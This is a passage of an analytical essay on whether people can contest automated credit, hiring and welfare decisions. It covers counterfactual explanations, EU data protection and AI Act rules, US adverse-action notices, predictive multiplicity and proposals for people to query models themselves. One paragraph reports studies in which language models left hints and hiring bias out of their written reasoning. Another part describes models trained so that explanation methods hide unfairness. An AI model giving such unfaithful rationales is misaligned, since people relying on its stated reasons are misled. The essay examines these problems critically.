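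Explaining the rule can also help people find mistakes in their own cases. Australia's robo-debt scheme spread each person's annual income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers appeared to earn money in fortnights when they had no work. Vredenburgh notes that after campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct mistaken debts without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

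Huang and Grote cite several legal scholars who derive a right to an explanation from the right to contest fully automated decisions, which European data protection law gives people. A person can't contest a decision she doesn't understand, they argue, so the law must also give her a right to an explanation. This argument is simpler than Vredenburgh's and has had more influence in court, but it entitles Marta only to as much explanation as contesting requires. If contesting means finding errors by the bank's own standards, the bank never has to defend the 80%. Vredenburgh's argument does better here, because she thinks explanations should also help people influence the rules.

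### How a counterfactual explanation works

Much of the technical work has gone into counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the inputs would have changed the outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed them for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The software looks for an imaginary applicant who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets a loan. If x is Marta's data, x′ is the imaginary applicant's data and f is the model's score, the task is to

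minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.80.

Here d is a measure of distance, which somebody has to choose. A common choice is to divide the change in each feature by s, the amount by which that feature typically varies between applicants, and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = |x′₁ − x₁| / s₁ + |x′₂ − x₂| / s₂ + …

Without the division, an extra €1,000 of income would count as a change a thousand times larger than an extra year in the same job.

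Suppose Marta earns €30,000 a year and owes €6,000 on her credit card. In a simple model, each €1,000 off the debt raises her score by two percentage points, and each €1,000 of added income raises it by one. She needs eight more points, so she could owe €4,000 less or earn €8,000 more. If debt typically varies by €5,000 between applicants and income by €8,000, the debt change is smaller relative to that variation. But if the bank measures each change as a percentage of Marta's current figure, the income change is smaller.

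| Change that would bring Marta to 80% | Distance, using typical variation | Distance, as a share of her current figure |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 less debt | 0.8 | 67% |
| €8,000 more income | 1.0 | 27% |

Both statements about Marta are true, and the bank's choice of distance determines which one she receives. The method is popular partly because the software only has to run the model many times, and nobody needs to understand how the model works inside.

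Suppose the bank writes to Marta that it would have approved her if her card debt had been €4,000 lower. This explanation is clear and might be useful, but it isn't quite advice, because the search that produced it treats the features as independent. If Marta pays off the debt from her savings, the drop in savings might lower her score. Huang and Grote describe proposals to model these causal links, so that the software recommends actions instead of producing imaginary data.

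The letter doesn't justify the bar. If the bar had been 76%, the letter would have said Marta needed €2,000 less debt, and if it had been 70%, she would have had her loan. The search uses whatever bar the bank has set, and the letter needn't mention it. Marta would read the same sentence whether the bank's directors had spent months weighing the harm of refusals or had kept the software's default setting.

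The bank could also give a counterfactual explanation by varying its own choices instead of Marta's data. By the arithmetic in the previous section, she would have got her loan if the bank had given enough weight to the harm of refusing a good payer. She would then know exactly what she and the bank disagree about. But the standard method doesn't produce this kind of explanation.

### What European data protection law requires

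Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, since the regulation uses that word only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025) that it did.

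A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

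The Court ruled that a person can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Its reasoning resembles the argument from the right to contest, in that people who can't understand the reasons for a decision before challenging it don't get the full protection of the right to challenge it. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't meet its duty by handing over a complicated formula or a description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation. If CK's real profile differed from the one the company had shown her, the company had to explain how it had reached the real one.

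Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law requires this weighing to happen case by case, so it doesn't allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

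This helps people subject to automated decisions, but it can be slow. An Austrian court had found against the company in October 2019, more than five years before the Luxembourg ruling, after which the case had to go back to Vienna. Someone who wins may still not see the formula, because the regulator or court can decide that she doesn't need to.

The judgment probably doesn't require a company to justify its standards. One could argue that a bank would have to reveal a bar of 80%, because it is among the "principles actually applied", but not explain why the bar is 80%. The Court relies on official guidelines under which a company should explain either the rationale behind a decision or the criteria it relied on, which suggests that the criteria alone can be enough. The Court's own example of an adequate explanation doesn't include the standard. If one company calculates a score and another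 decides which scores are good enough, the first may not know the reason for the bar.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection right, which applies to decisions made solely by automated means, Article 86 also covers decisions made by people, such as a loan officer who considers an applicant's credit score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the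 person the same right.

Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, although the Act's duties for high-risk systems like these, which were due to begin that month, have been postponed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), an amending law moved those duties to 2 December 2027, while the rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. That law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it did not change the start date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

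In practice it may give people very little for now. The rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk yet. For high-risk systems that came into use before the postponed rules begin, the amending law also applies the Act to operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this would exempt a bank that starts using a scoring system today and leaves its design alone. Courts may read the provisions more generously, but Marta can't rely on that.

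Enforcement of Article 86 also looks weaker than that of other parts of the Act. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), doesn't include Article 86 among the duties whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Member states have to set their own penalties for breaches of it.

Article 86 doesn't mention the reasons for a standard. A court could decide that the standard is one of the "main elements" of a refusal, since the score means little without it. But a bank could then comply by stating the standard without justifying it.

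### American adverse-action notices

For about half a century, lenders in the United States have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must send her an adverse-action notice with the specific, principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, doesn't allow the lender to say only that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The same duty applies whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

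The reasons can be very brief, though. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, even if the lender means that she hasn't lived at her address for long. The commentary also states that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. Marta's notice might therefore name only her card debt and her income. She would learn the factors, but not the lender's threshold, the reason for it, or how much lower her debt needed to be.

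American job applicants generally get less than this. Vredenburgh observes that discrimination law requires an employer to justify its methods once a suspicious statistical pattern appears, not after every rejection. She defends the difference by arguing that one refusal of credit usually matters more than one employer's rejection. That seems right when employers choose independently, but less convincing when many of them use the same screening software, as in the Workday case. Her own reasoning supports this doubt, since she thinks detailed explanations matter less when institutions use a variety of criteria.

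### Can people use the reasons they get?

Some critics think that explanations would not help most of the people who receive them. Huang and Grote summarise an argument that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. Counterfactual explanations partly avoid this problem, because nearly everyone can follow them. Psychologists find that between the ages of about five and twelve, children develop the ability to reason about how the past might have gone differently. But Marta can understand a sentence about her card debt and still not know whether it points to a mistake.

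Vredenburgh answers that institutions should provide free experts and advocates as well as explanations. When Indiana automated its welfare decisions, some people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. Caseworkers can also argue on a client's behalf, and because they see many cases, they can notice patterns that no single applicant could. Vredenburgh thinks the cost is tolerable, since experts mostly need to know how the institution works, not the details of each decision. Still, providing this help costs considerably more than including a written explanation in a letter.

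A related worry is that an explanation simple enough to understand may be too simple to be accurate. Vredenburgh accepts that a bank may use a complex model and describe it with general rules that are only approximately true. But she thinks an institution shouldn't use a system that distributes serious harms, or things to which people are entitled, if nobody can explain it well enough for people to follow its rules. She would accept rougher explanations when a system distributes benefits and less depends on each decision, provided that everyone competing for the benefit is about equally well informed.

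### Explanations that mislead

A refusal usually has many true counterfactual explanations, and the deployer chooses which to give. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, who would have been hired with one more year of experience, and would also have been hired if he were white. An employer that gives him only the first explanation, though it is true, hides what he most needs to know, which is that his race affected the decision. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whose work Huang and Grote discuss, call this explanation hacking.

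Requiring the employer to give its main reason wouldn't solve the problem. Even if Kenji's lack of experience did count most, Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to challenge the decision if a change of race alone would have reversed it. Checking each forbidden characteristic separately isn't enough either, because a model might reject a woman and still reject her if she were a man or if she were white, but accept her if she were both. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023. For this reason, Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model.

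Besides choosing among true explanations, deployers can obtain misleading ones. Vredenburgh cites 2020 work by Dimanov and colleagues showing that developers can train a model so that several standard explanation methods fail to reveal its unfairness. Even an honest explanation gives limited grounds for a challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* argues that common explanation methods can show that a model makes errors about people similar to Marta, but not that it made one about her.

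Language models raise the problem in a new form, because they can write a fluent justification for any decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The models in Karvonen and Marks's 2025 hiring experiments also left their bias out of their written reasoning. A rationale that discusses only the candidates' qualifications would also leave out the effect of CV order that Roy and colleagues found in 2026. The two 2025 studies tested older models and don't show how often current models do this in real hiring, but an employer can't assume that a plausible rationale is the true one.

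The European ruling requires a company to explain the principles it "actually applied", so a rationale that the model composed afterwards might not qualify. A more reliable method than asking the model for its reasons is to change one detail in the CV, run the model again several times and see whether the result changes.

Vredenburgh's view also has the advantage that the explanations she wants don't depend on what happened inside the decision maker. She asks for the rule and the reasons for it, and an employer that applies written criteria can supply both. But an employer that told a model to "shortlist strong candidates" has no rule to report beyond those three words. On her view, that is the employer's failing, and generated text can't make up for it.

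### Do machines face a higher standard than people?

Critics of a right to explanation ask why models should have to explain their decisions better than human decision makers, who can also be opaque. A loan officer who turns down an applicant may not know what really influenced him, and he may have thought of the reason he gives only after deciding. People usually accept a reason like "your debts are too high" from him without asking how his brain reached the decision.

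Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, in most cases, the explanations people demand are superfluous, impossible to provide or not the best way to get what matters. They apply this argument to explanations of whole systems as well as of single decisions. They also object that defenders of a right to an explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. Sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare to support a right.

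The complaint about double standards is a good objection to anyone who wants banks to open up their models but doesn't want loan officers to explain their decisions. It has less force against Vredenburgh, who applies the same right to human bureaucracies. She points out that British employers must already give reasons for a dismissal if the employee asks. American lenders must also give applicants reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. It is also fair to ask somewhat more of machines, because doing so takes less effort. A bank can rerun its model with a different income in a fraction of a second, which it can't do with a loan officer.

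The argument about rarity is harder to answer, because it depends partly on how often explanations would expose bad decisions that nothing else would. The health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could support either side. An explanation of one patient's score would probably have looked fine, but a sentence stating that the score predicted spending would have exposed the problem. Karlan and Kugelberg could reply that the developer could have published that fact, or an auditor could have discovered it, without any patient having a right to it. Vredenburgh answers that people who depend on a decision maker's willingness to explain have no protection when it prefers not to.

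## The view that people need evidence and the power to test the system

Suppose the bank truthfully explains to Marta that her card debt counted against her when it refused her loan. She still can't check whether the bank had the right figure for that debt, or whether another equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Some researchers argue that she needs evidence about the decision, and that the bank should let her run her own tests.

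### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König's *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* formalizes this view, starting from its distinction between normatively and epistemically correct decisions. Let y be 1 if Marta would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let x be her true data, p(x) the true probability that someone with that data repays, and τ the bank's threshold. Lending to her is normatively correct if y = 1 and epistemically correct if p(x) > τ. The bank actually lends if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is its model and x̃ is the data in its file.

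The bank can't observe y or p(x), so its decision can differ from either of the correct ones. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it isn't normatively correct, and epistemically contestable if it isn't epistemically correct. They think the bank should reverse a decision when Marta has good enough evidence that it is incorrect in either sense, because the bank is already committed to lending to people who will repay and to applying its own bar.

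### Why a strange explanation proves so little

Explanation methods can expose odd behaviour. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a well-known German credit dataset and found that it refused one applicant who requested 1,344 but approved the same applicant for 1,382, though asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a better risk. The tree was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so a real bank probably wouldn't use it. But an applicant who found something similar in a better model might well think she had won her case.

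She would be relying on the intuition that two nearly identical people should get the same decision. Suppose the intuition is sound here, so the correct decision is the same for her and for her near twin in the counterfactual explanation. The model gives them different decisions, so it must be wrong about one of them, but that could be the twin.

The paper proves this with a toy example. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which is also their true chance of repaying, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's score is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else. One applicant has an x of 0.20, and a similar applicant has an x of 0.26.

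| | Applicant | Near twin |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of repaying | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Correct decision | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model's score | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Model's decision | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant has found a real mistake, but it is the twin's approval. The bank was right to refuse her.

LIME, another common method, proves even less. It runs the model on many slightly altered copies of a person's data and fits a simple formula to the scores, with one weight for each feature. A negative weight on income would clash with the intuition that, other things being equal, earning more makes repayment more likely. If the intuition is sound and the formula fits well enough, some score near the applicant must be wrong. (The fit is good enough if the formula's average squared error is smaller than the variance that the suspicious feature contributes to the formula's output. The proof also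 assumes that LIME varies the features independently.) But a wrong score needn't lead to a wrong decision. In the toy example, the model gives a score of 0.8 to a person whose true chance of repayment is 0.6, and its scores fall as the true chance rises. But both numbers are above the bar, and the model correctly approves this person and everyone nearby.

A third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that are nearly enough by themselves to settle the model's decision. In the German data, one such rule led to refusal for applicants with certain kinds of current account and loans longer than 31.5 months. Someone might reasonably hold a conflicting rule, that long loans are fine for people with enough savings. If the share of nearby cases covered by both rules is larger than the share that are exceptions to the first rule, the model must be deciding some of the cases covered by both wrongly,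 though again the applicant's own case may not be one of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues rank contestability in four levels, which can be illustrated by an applicant whom a bank has refused. The lowest level, "somewhere inaccuracy", means that the model gives a wrong score in some case similar to hers, and this is the most that LIME can show. The second, "somewhere contestability", means that the model makes a wrong decision in a similar case, which counterfactuals and Anchors can establish. Almost every model is wrong somewhere, so the bank can admit such a mistake and still stand by its refusal. Only the two highest levels, epistemic and normative contestability, concern the decision about the applicant herself.

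This argument is about accuracy, but an explanation can expose discrimination even when the model predicts well, as in Kenji's case. The four levels also concern what should reverse a decision, whereas Huang and Grote's triggering standard requires only a good enough reason to review it. The German applicant's odd result might reasonably give a bank that reason.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

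The simplest evidence that could overturn a decision is an error in the file, such as the one about Marta's paid-off car loan. If the model approves her on the corrected data, the bank's refusal was epistemically incorrect. This proof assumes that the model decides correctly when its data is correct, which a bank that relies on the model can hardly deny. To use this argument, Marta needs to see her data and run the model on the corrected version.

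She might also have relevant facts that the model doesn't use, such as a hospital stay that caused her missed payments. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history of her essay. They appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They also offer a theorem that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, provided the predictions are as good as the data allows.

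The theorem is stated for any bar, but the proof works only at 50%, because it counts every wrong decision equally. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 81% chance of repaying, and the bar is 80%. The bank lends to all of them, and 19 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a 90% chance and 50 with a 72% chance. The bank now lends only to the first group, of whom 5 default, and refuses the second group, of whom 36 would have repaid. It makes 41 wrong decisions instead of 19. But the bank treats a default as four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, so its weighted losses fall from 76 to 56. Someone who cares more about wrongful refusals could still think the result was worse.

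In practice, the bank has no model that includes hospital stays, so Marta has to argue for how much hers should matter, and somebody has to judge her argument. Applicants also tend to volunteer only the facts that help them, whereas the theorem assumes that the bank learns the extra facts about everyone. Even so, European data protection law gives some support to this kind of challenge. People subject to solely automated decisions have a right to express their point of view, which Freiesleben and colleagues read as including a right to submit new information.

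### When equally good models disagree

Developers make many choices while training a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the group of similarly accurate models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

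Suppose the bank trains ten such models, and four of them approve Marta. Either approving or refusing her is epistemically correct.

| Correct decision | Models that are wrong about Marta | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The six that refuse her | 60% |
| Refuse | The four that approve her | 40% |

Whichever decision is correct, at least 40% of the models are wrong about her. If the bank's model was in effect picked at random from this pool, the estimated chance that the model would decide her case wrongly is at least 40%. In general, the minimum is the smaller of two shares, the models that approve and the models that refuse.

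This estimate assumes that Marta's data is correct, that the ten models are random results of the same process that produced the bank's model, and that the bank has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others. Ten is also a small sample, and on average small samples make the minimum look lower than it is. "Wrong" here means wrong given the true probability and the 80% bar, so Marta can't learn from the estimate whether she would have repaid.

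The 40% also describes the risk before anyone knows which model the bank will pick, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. If refusing Marta is correct, the bank's model classified her correctly and the four models that would have approved her did not. The probability that the refusal was wrong depends on how likely it is that she should have been approved, and a six-to-four split doesn't establish that. The disagreement is a good reason to review her case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest.

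Agreement between models doesn't prove that a prediction is correct either. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. Ten models trained to predict medical costs could agree about a Black patient and all understate how ill she is.

Disagreement between models may also be uncommon. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. They built 78 alternative models with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups, then tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, even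 though they gave quite different weights to the same features. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cutoff. Multiplicity might therefore help someone who just missed it, but most people would learn that the other models would have decided the same way.

How much the models disagree depends partly on how someone builds the pool. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) created artificial data in which half the cases were coin flips. Models trained on one fixed sample mostly agreed with each other and missed many of these cases. Training 200 models on random resamples of the same data came much closer to the truth. Frohnapfel and colleagues admitted any model within ten percentage points of the best one's accuracy, whereas Singh and Castillo allowed a difference of only about one point.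 A bank could therefore show agreement by training near-copies of its own model, and a critic could show disagreement by letting in poor ones.

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act supports measuring disagreement for each individual, because it asks providers to report accuracy for "specific persons". The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider might reply that figures for groups are enough. This reporting duty is among those postponed until December 2027, and the information would go to the bank, not to Marta.

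Someone also has to decide what to do when models disagree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes correcting the models to reduce disagreement, which can make them somewhat less accurate. Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a "built-in appeal", since people get the benefit of a successful objection without having to make one. In their test, the rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of the people who didn't reoffend, compared with 43.0% for single models built without the search for smaller gaps between groups. But it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0% for the single models.

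They defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. A bank that followed the rule would lend to Marta if even one of its ten models approved her, which would be much like lowering the approval threshold for borderline applicants. The bank could just as consistently refuse everyone whom any model refused. Choosing between these rules means deciding who bears the risk when the models disagree, and that decision is another encoded value.

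### Letting people run their own tests

Huang and Grote would let people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, partly so that people can use what they know about themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue but wouldn't if he ate meat. This makes sense for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so he has a good argument that the usual pattern doesn't apply to him.

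Yaojun needs to know a fair amount of medicine to make that argument. People can also have the relevant facts without realising they matter, like a patient who can't tell her doctor which change in her routine is causing her headaches. Huang and Grote, like Vredenburgh, would therefore provide case workers. A case worker could help Marta decide whether to test the most likely explanations first or spread her queries across different kinds of factor.

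Matthew Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* proposes a legal procedure based on a similar idea. A person would have 30 days after an unfavourable decision to request access to the version of the model used. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her data. For each one, she would get a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, but no information about the model's internals. If the organisation hadn't kept that version of the model, the presumption would be in her favour.

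In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old engineer scores 0.42 on a hiring test where the passing score is 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. Replacing the names of older software with newer equivalents instead raises it to 0.69. Neither result proves discrimination, but either would entitle her to appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference. Replying that a human made the final decision wouldn't be enough. The employer should still explain why the score is so sensitive to these changes or, if the score didn't influence that person, why it uses the system.

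A change that didn't reverse the outcome could also be grounds for appeal. It would have to move the applicant by more than 15 percentile points (5 if she was close to the bar) or be one of at least three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination. Stewart offers these numbers as starting points for regulators and bases them partly on informal tests of how much scores vary by chance. A language model may score the same CV differently each time, so an applicant might need several queries to confirm one result.

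### What happened in 168 legal cases

Stewart thinks that current law concentrates too much on the first of five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- The person doesn't know why the organisation made the decision.
- She gets an explanation but has no evidence with which to check it.
- She has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- She can appeal, but the reviewers have no clear standards.
- She wins, and nobody corrects the decision.

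To see how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. A case counted as a success if it led to a judgment for the plaintiff, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Successes among resolved cases | Unresolved cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 of 51 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 of 58 | 30 |
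| Any access | 101 of 109 | 31 |
| None | 1 of 11 | 17 |

The quality of the organisation's explanation made little difference. Cases with evidence succeeded more than 90% of the time whether the explanation was good, partial or missing. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no evidence failed. The only success without evidence came after mass lockouts from California's unemployment benefits, which the state reversed under pressure from the public and legislators. Six of the eight cases that failed despite evidence were claims against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to the immunity American law gives platforms for what their users post.

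The gap between 93% and 9% is much weaker support for evidence rights than it appears. Stewart says the pattern almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and pursue. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Government agencies had evidence in all of their resolved cases, so we can learn little from their successes about what an applicant like Marta could do with it. Forty-eight cases were unresolved, including most of those without evidence.

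The coding has problems too. One researcher classified every case and rechecked 50 of them two weeks later. In borderline cases, the paper counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a case could count as having evidence because it was well prepared. The totals also vary within the paper, as another table gives one success in 13 cases without evidence, but the full case list contains 14. Three of the losses on that list were claims by Uber and Lyft drivers that failed because of arbitration agreements, so better evidence wouldn't have helped.

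### Gaming, copying, privacy and cost

Letting people test a model could teach them to game it. Some of what they learn would be harmless. If Marta discovers that paying off her card would help, and pays it off, she probably becomes a safer borrower. The problem is when applicants change something that predicts repayment without affecting it, such as how they describe their job. Huang and Grote add that well-off people tend to be better placed to do this, so it could increase inequality.

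Stewart replies that civil rights groups have tested American landlords since 1968 by sending pairs of applicants who differ only in a characteristic such as race, and that this never led to the gaming that people feared. This is only modest reassurance, because a landlord's yes or no reveals much less than a series of exact scores. For systems that detect fraud, where gaming is the main danger, Stewart would let licensed representatives do the testing.

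Competitors might also use queries to copy a model. Stewart argues that 50 queries can explore less than 1% of the possible inputs to a typical system. That may protect a complicated model but not a simple one. RisCanvi, for example, uses logistic regression with 43 features. If each feature has one weight, the formula has 44 unknown numbers including the constant, so 44 well-chosen queries that returned exact scores would be enough to work them all out. Rounding the scores would make this harder, but it would also hide small effects from people with honest questions.

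Queries can also leak private information about the people whose data trained the model. Huang and Grote note that existing methods for limiting these leaks work only if the number of queries is limited. Each extra query gives Marta a better chance of finding what she needs but puts other people's privacy at slightly more risk. Huang and Grote suggest weighing the two according to what is at stake in the decision.

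Stewart estimates that a testing system would add less than 10% to the cost of deployment, based on figures like those for credit reports in the United States. About 200 million consumers there file some 8 million disputes a year, which cost $40 million to $80 million to handle at $5 to $10 each. Case workers could cost much more, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is tolerable. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision.

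The organisation might also cheat by recognising test queries and giving them fairer answers than it gives real applicants, much as some carmakers programmed their cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently.

### What tests could reveal about the bank's standards

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside challenges to the bar itself because, they reason, most disputes end in negotiation, and an organisation is more likely to concede to an argument based on its own principles. As a result, none of the three kinds of evidence they describe could show that a bar of 80% is too high.

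Tests could at least help Marta find the approval threshold. She could vary her card debt in the test version to find where the answer changes. Six queries, each halving the remaining range, would locate that point to within €100, and the score there would be the threshold, 80%. If the system returned only yes or no, she would learn how much card debt the bank would accept from her, but not the threshold score.

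She could also find out whether the bank applies the same threshold to everyone. Suppose that changing her recorded sex left her score at 72% but turned the refusal into an approval. The model would be giving men and women with her record the same score, but the bank would be applying a different threshold or an extra rule to one sex. To see this, she would need both the score and the final decision. Freiesleben and colleagues ask only for access to the model's predictions, which wouldn't reveal rules that the bank applies afterwards.

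Factors that the system ignores are harder to test, because Marta can't change a field that doesn't exist. But if she had a list of the fields, she could see that the bank has none for a hospital stay and argue that it should. Testing might also give people reason to suspect a bad target variable. If a patient's score rose when she added past medical bills but barely moved when she added signs of serious illness, she might suspect that the model was predicting costs, though she would have to think of running that test.

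She could not learn from any query why the bank chose 80%, or whether it gave any weight to the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid. Stewart's procedure comes closer to addressing that question than the formal framework does, because an employer must justify a suspicious difference and an independent adjudicator decides whether the justification is good enough. If a CV scores better with "25 years' experience" than with "extensive experience", the adjudicator has to decide whether exact length of service should matter for the job. But all four of Stewart's grounds for appeal depend on a score or outcome changing when the applicant changes her details, so she could not use them to challenge a threshold that is too high for everyone.

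## The view that a person must be able to change the decision

On this view, contestability depends above all on an appeal to a person with the authority to change the outcome. Suppose Marta finds proof that her paid-off car loan is still lowering her score. She needs someone who will look at the proof and can approve her loan. Reasons and evidence matter mainly because they help her win that appeal.

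### The argument from due process

In American law, the idea comes from due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. *contestability and law*, a Columbia University slide lecture, gives the example of welfare. Recipients have a right to keep their payments unless the government follows due process to stop them, and due process requires that recipients be able to challenge the decision.

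The leading case is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court required New York to hold a hearing before cutting off someone's welfare. The state had to tell recipients its reasons, let them present evidence and question witnesses, and use a decision maker who had no part in the original decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court explained how to decide how much procedure the government owes in other cases. Judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much a further safeguard would reduce it, and what that safeguard would cost the government. By this reasoning, losing a home calls for a fuller hearing than losing a phone contract.

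Constitutional due process binds governments, so Marta cannot invoke it against a private bank. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that there is a good case for a right to contest significant AI decisions, including those of private companies. They observe that American proposals had mostly favoured system-wide measures, such as impact assessments and audits, over individual appeals, whereas European law uses both. They also accept that appeals could reduce the savings from automation, and that people who trust machines too much may be biased against anyone who challenges a machine's decision.

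Another shortcoming of hearings, more important for disputes about values, is that they can't be used to challenge the rule itself. As the Columbia slides note, the government must provide due process when it uses its powers against an individual, but not when it enacts a law. A welfare recipient can use her hearing to argue that her income is below the limit, but not that the limit is too low. To change the limit, she has to rely on elections and legislators. Marta has no vote on her bank's credit committee, so a right to contest that copies only the hearing would give her no comparable way to change the bank's rules.

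### What a procedure leaves to the deployer

Kaminski and Urban classify contestation procedures in two ways. The first is whether the law sets out the steps in detail (a contestation rule) or states a general requirement and leaves the steps to the organisation (a contestation standard). The second is whether the law provides mainly a procedure or also establishes a substantive right, which determines when the person should win. The four existing schemes they examine fit roughly as follows.

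| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | American takedown notices for online copyright | American disputes over credit card charges |
| General standard | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

The credit card scheme gives the company the least discretion. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, and it may not try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The statute also lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived.

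American copyright law also sets out precise steps. A website removes material when a copyright owner complains, and restores it if the user objects and the owner doesn't sue. The website never has to decide who is right. Under the right to be forgotten, people can ask a search engine to stop listing certain results about them, such as outdated ones. The search engine designs the process itself and weighs each request against the public's interest in the information.

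The GDPR's right to contest leaves a bank the most freedom. The bank chooses how Marta appeals, who hears her, how long it takes and what counts as a good objection. Kaminski and Urban found that regulators had given no meaningful guidance on any of this. More detailed steps would help Marta with her car loan, because everyone agrees that a false record is a mistake. They wouldn't help her with the 80% bar unless the law also included some standard for when a bar is too high.

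### How a review works, step by step

A review that could correct Marta's refusal would go through eight steps.

1. The bank gives her notice that an automated score contributed to the refusal, and tells her how to appeal.
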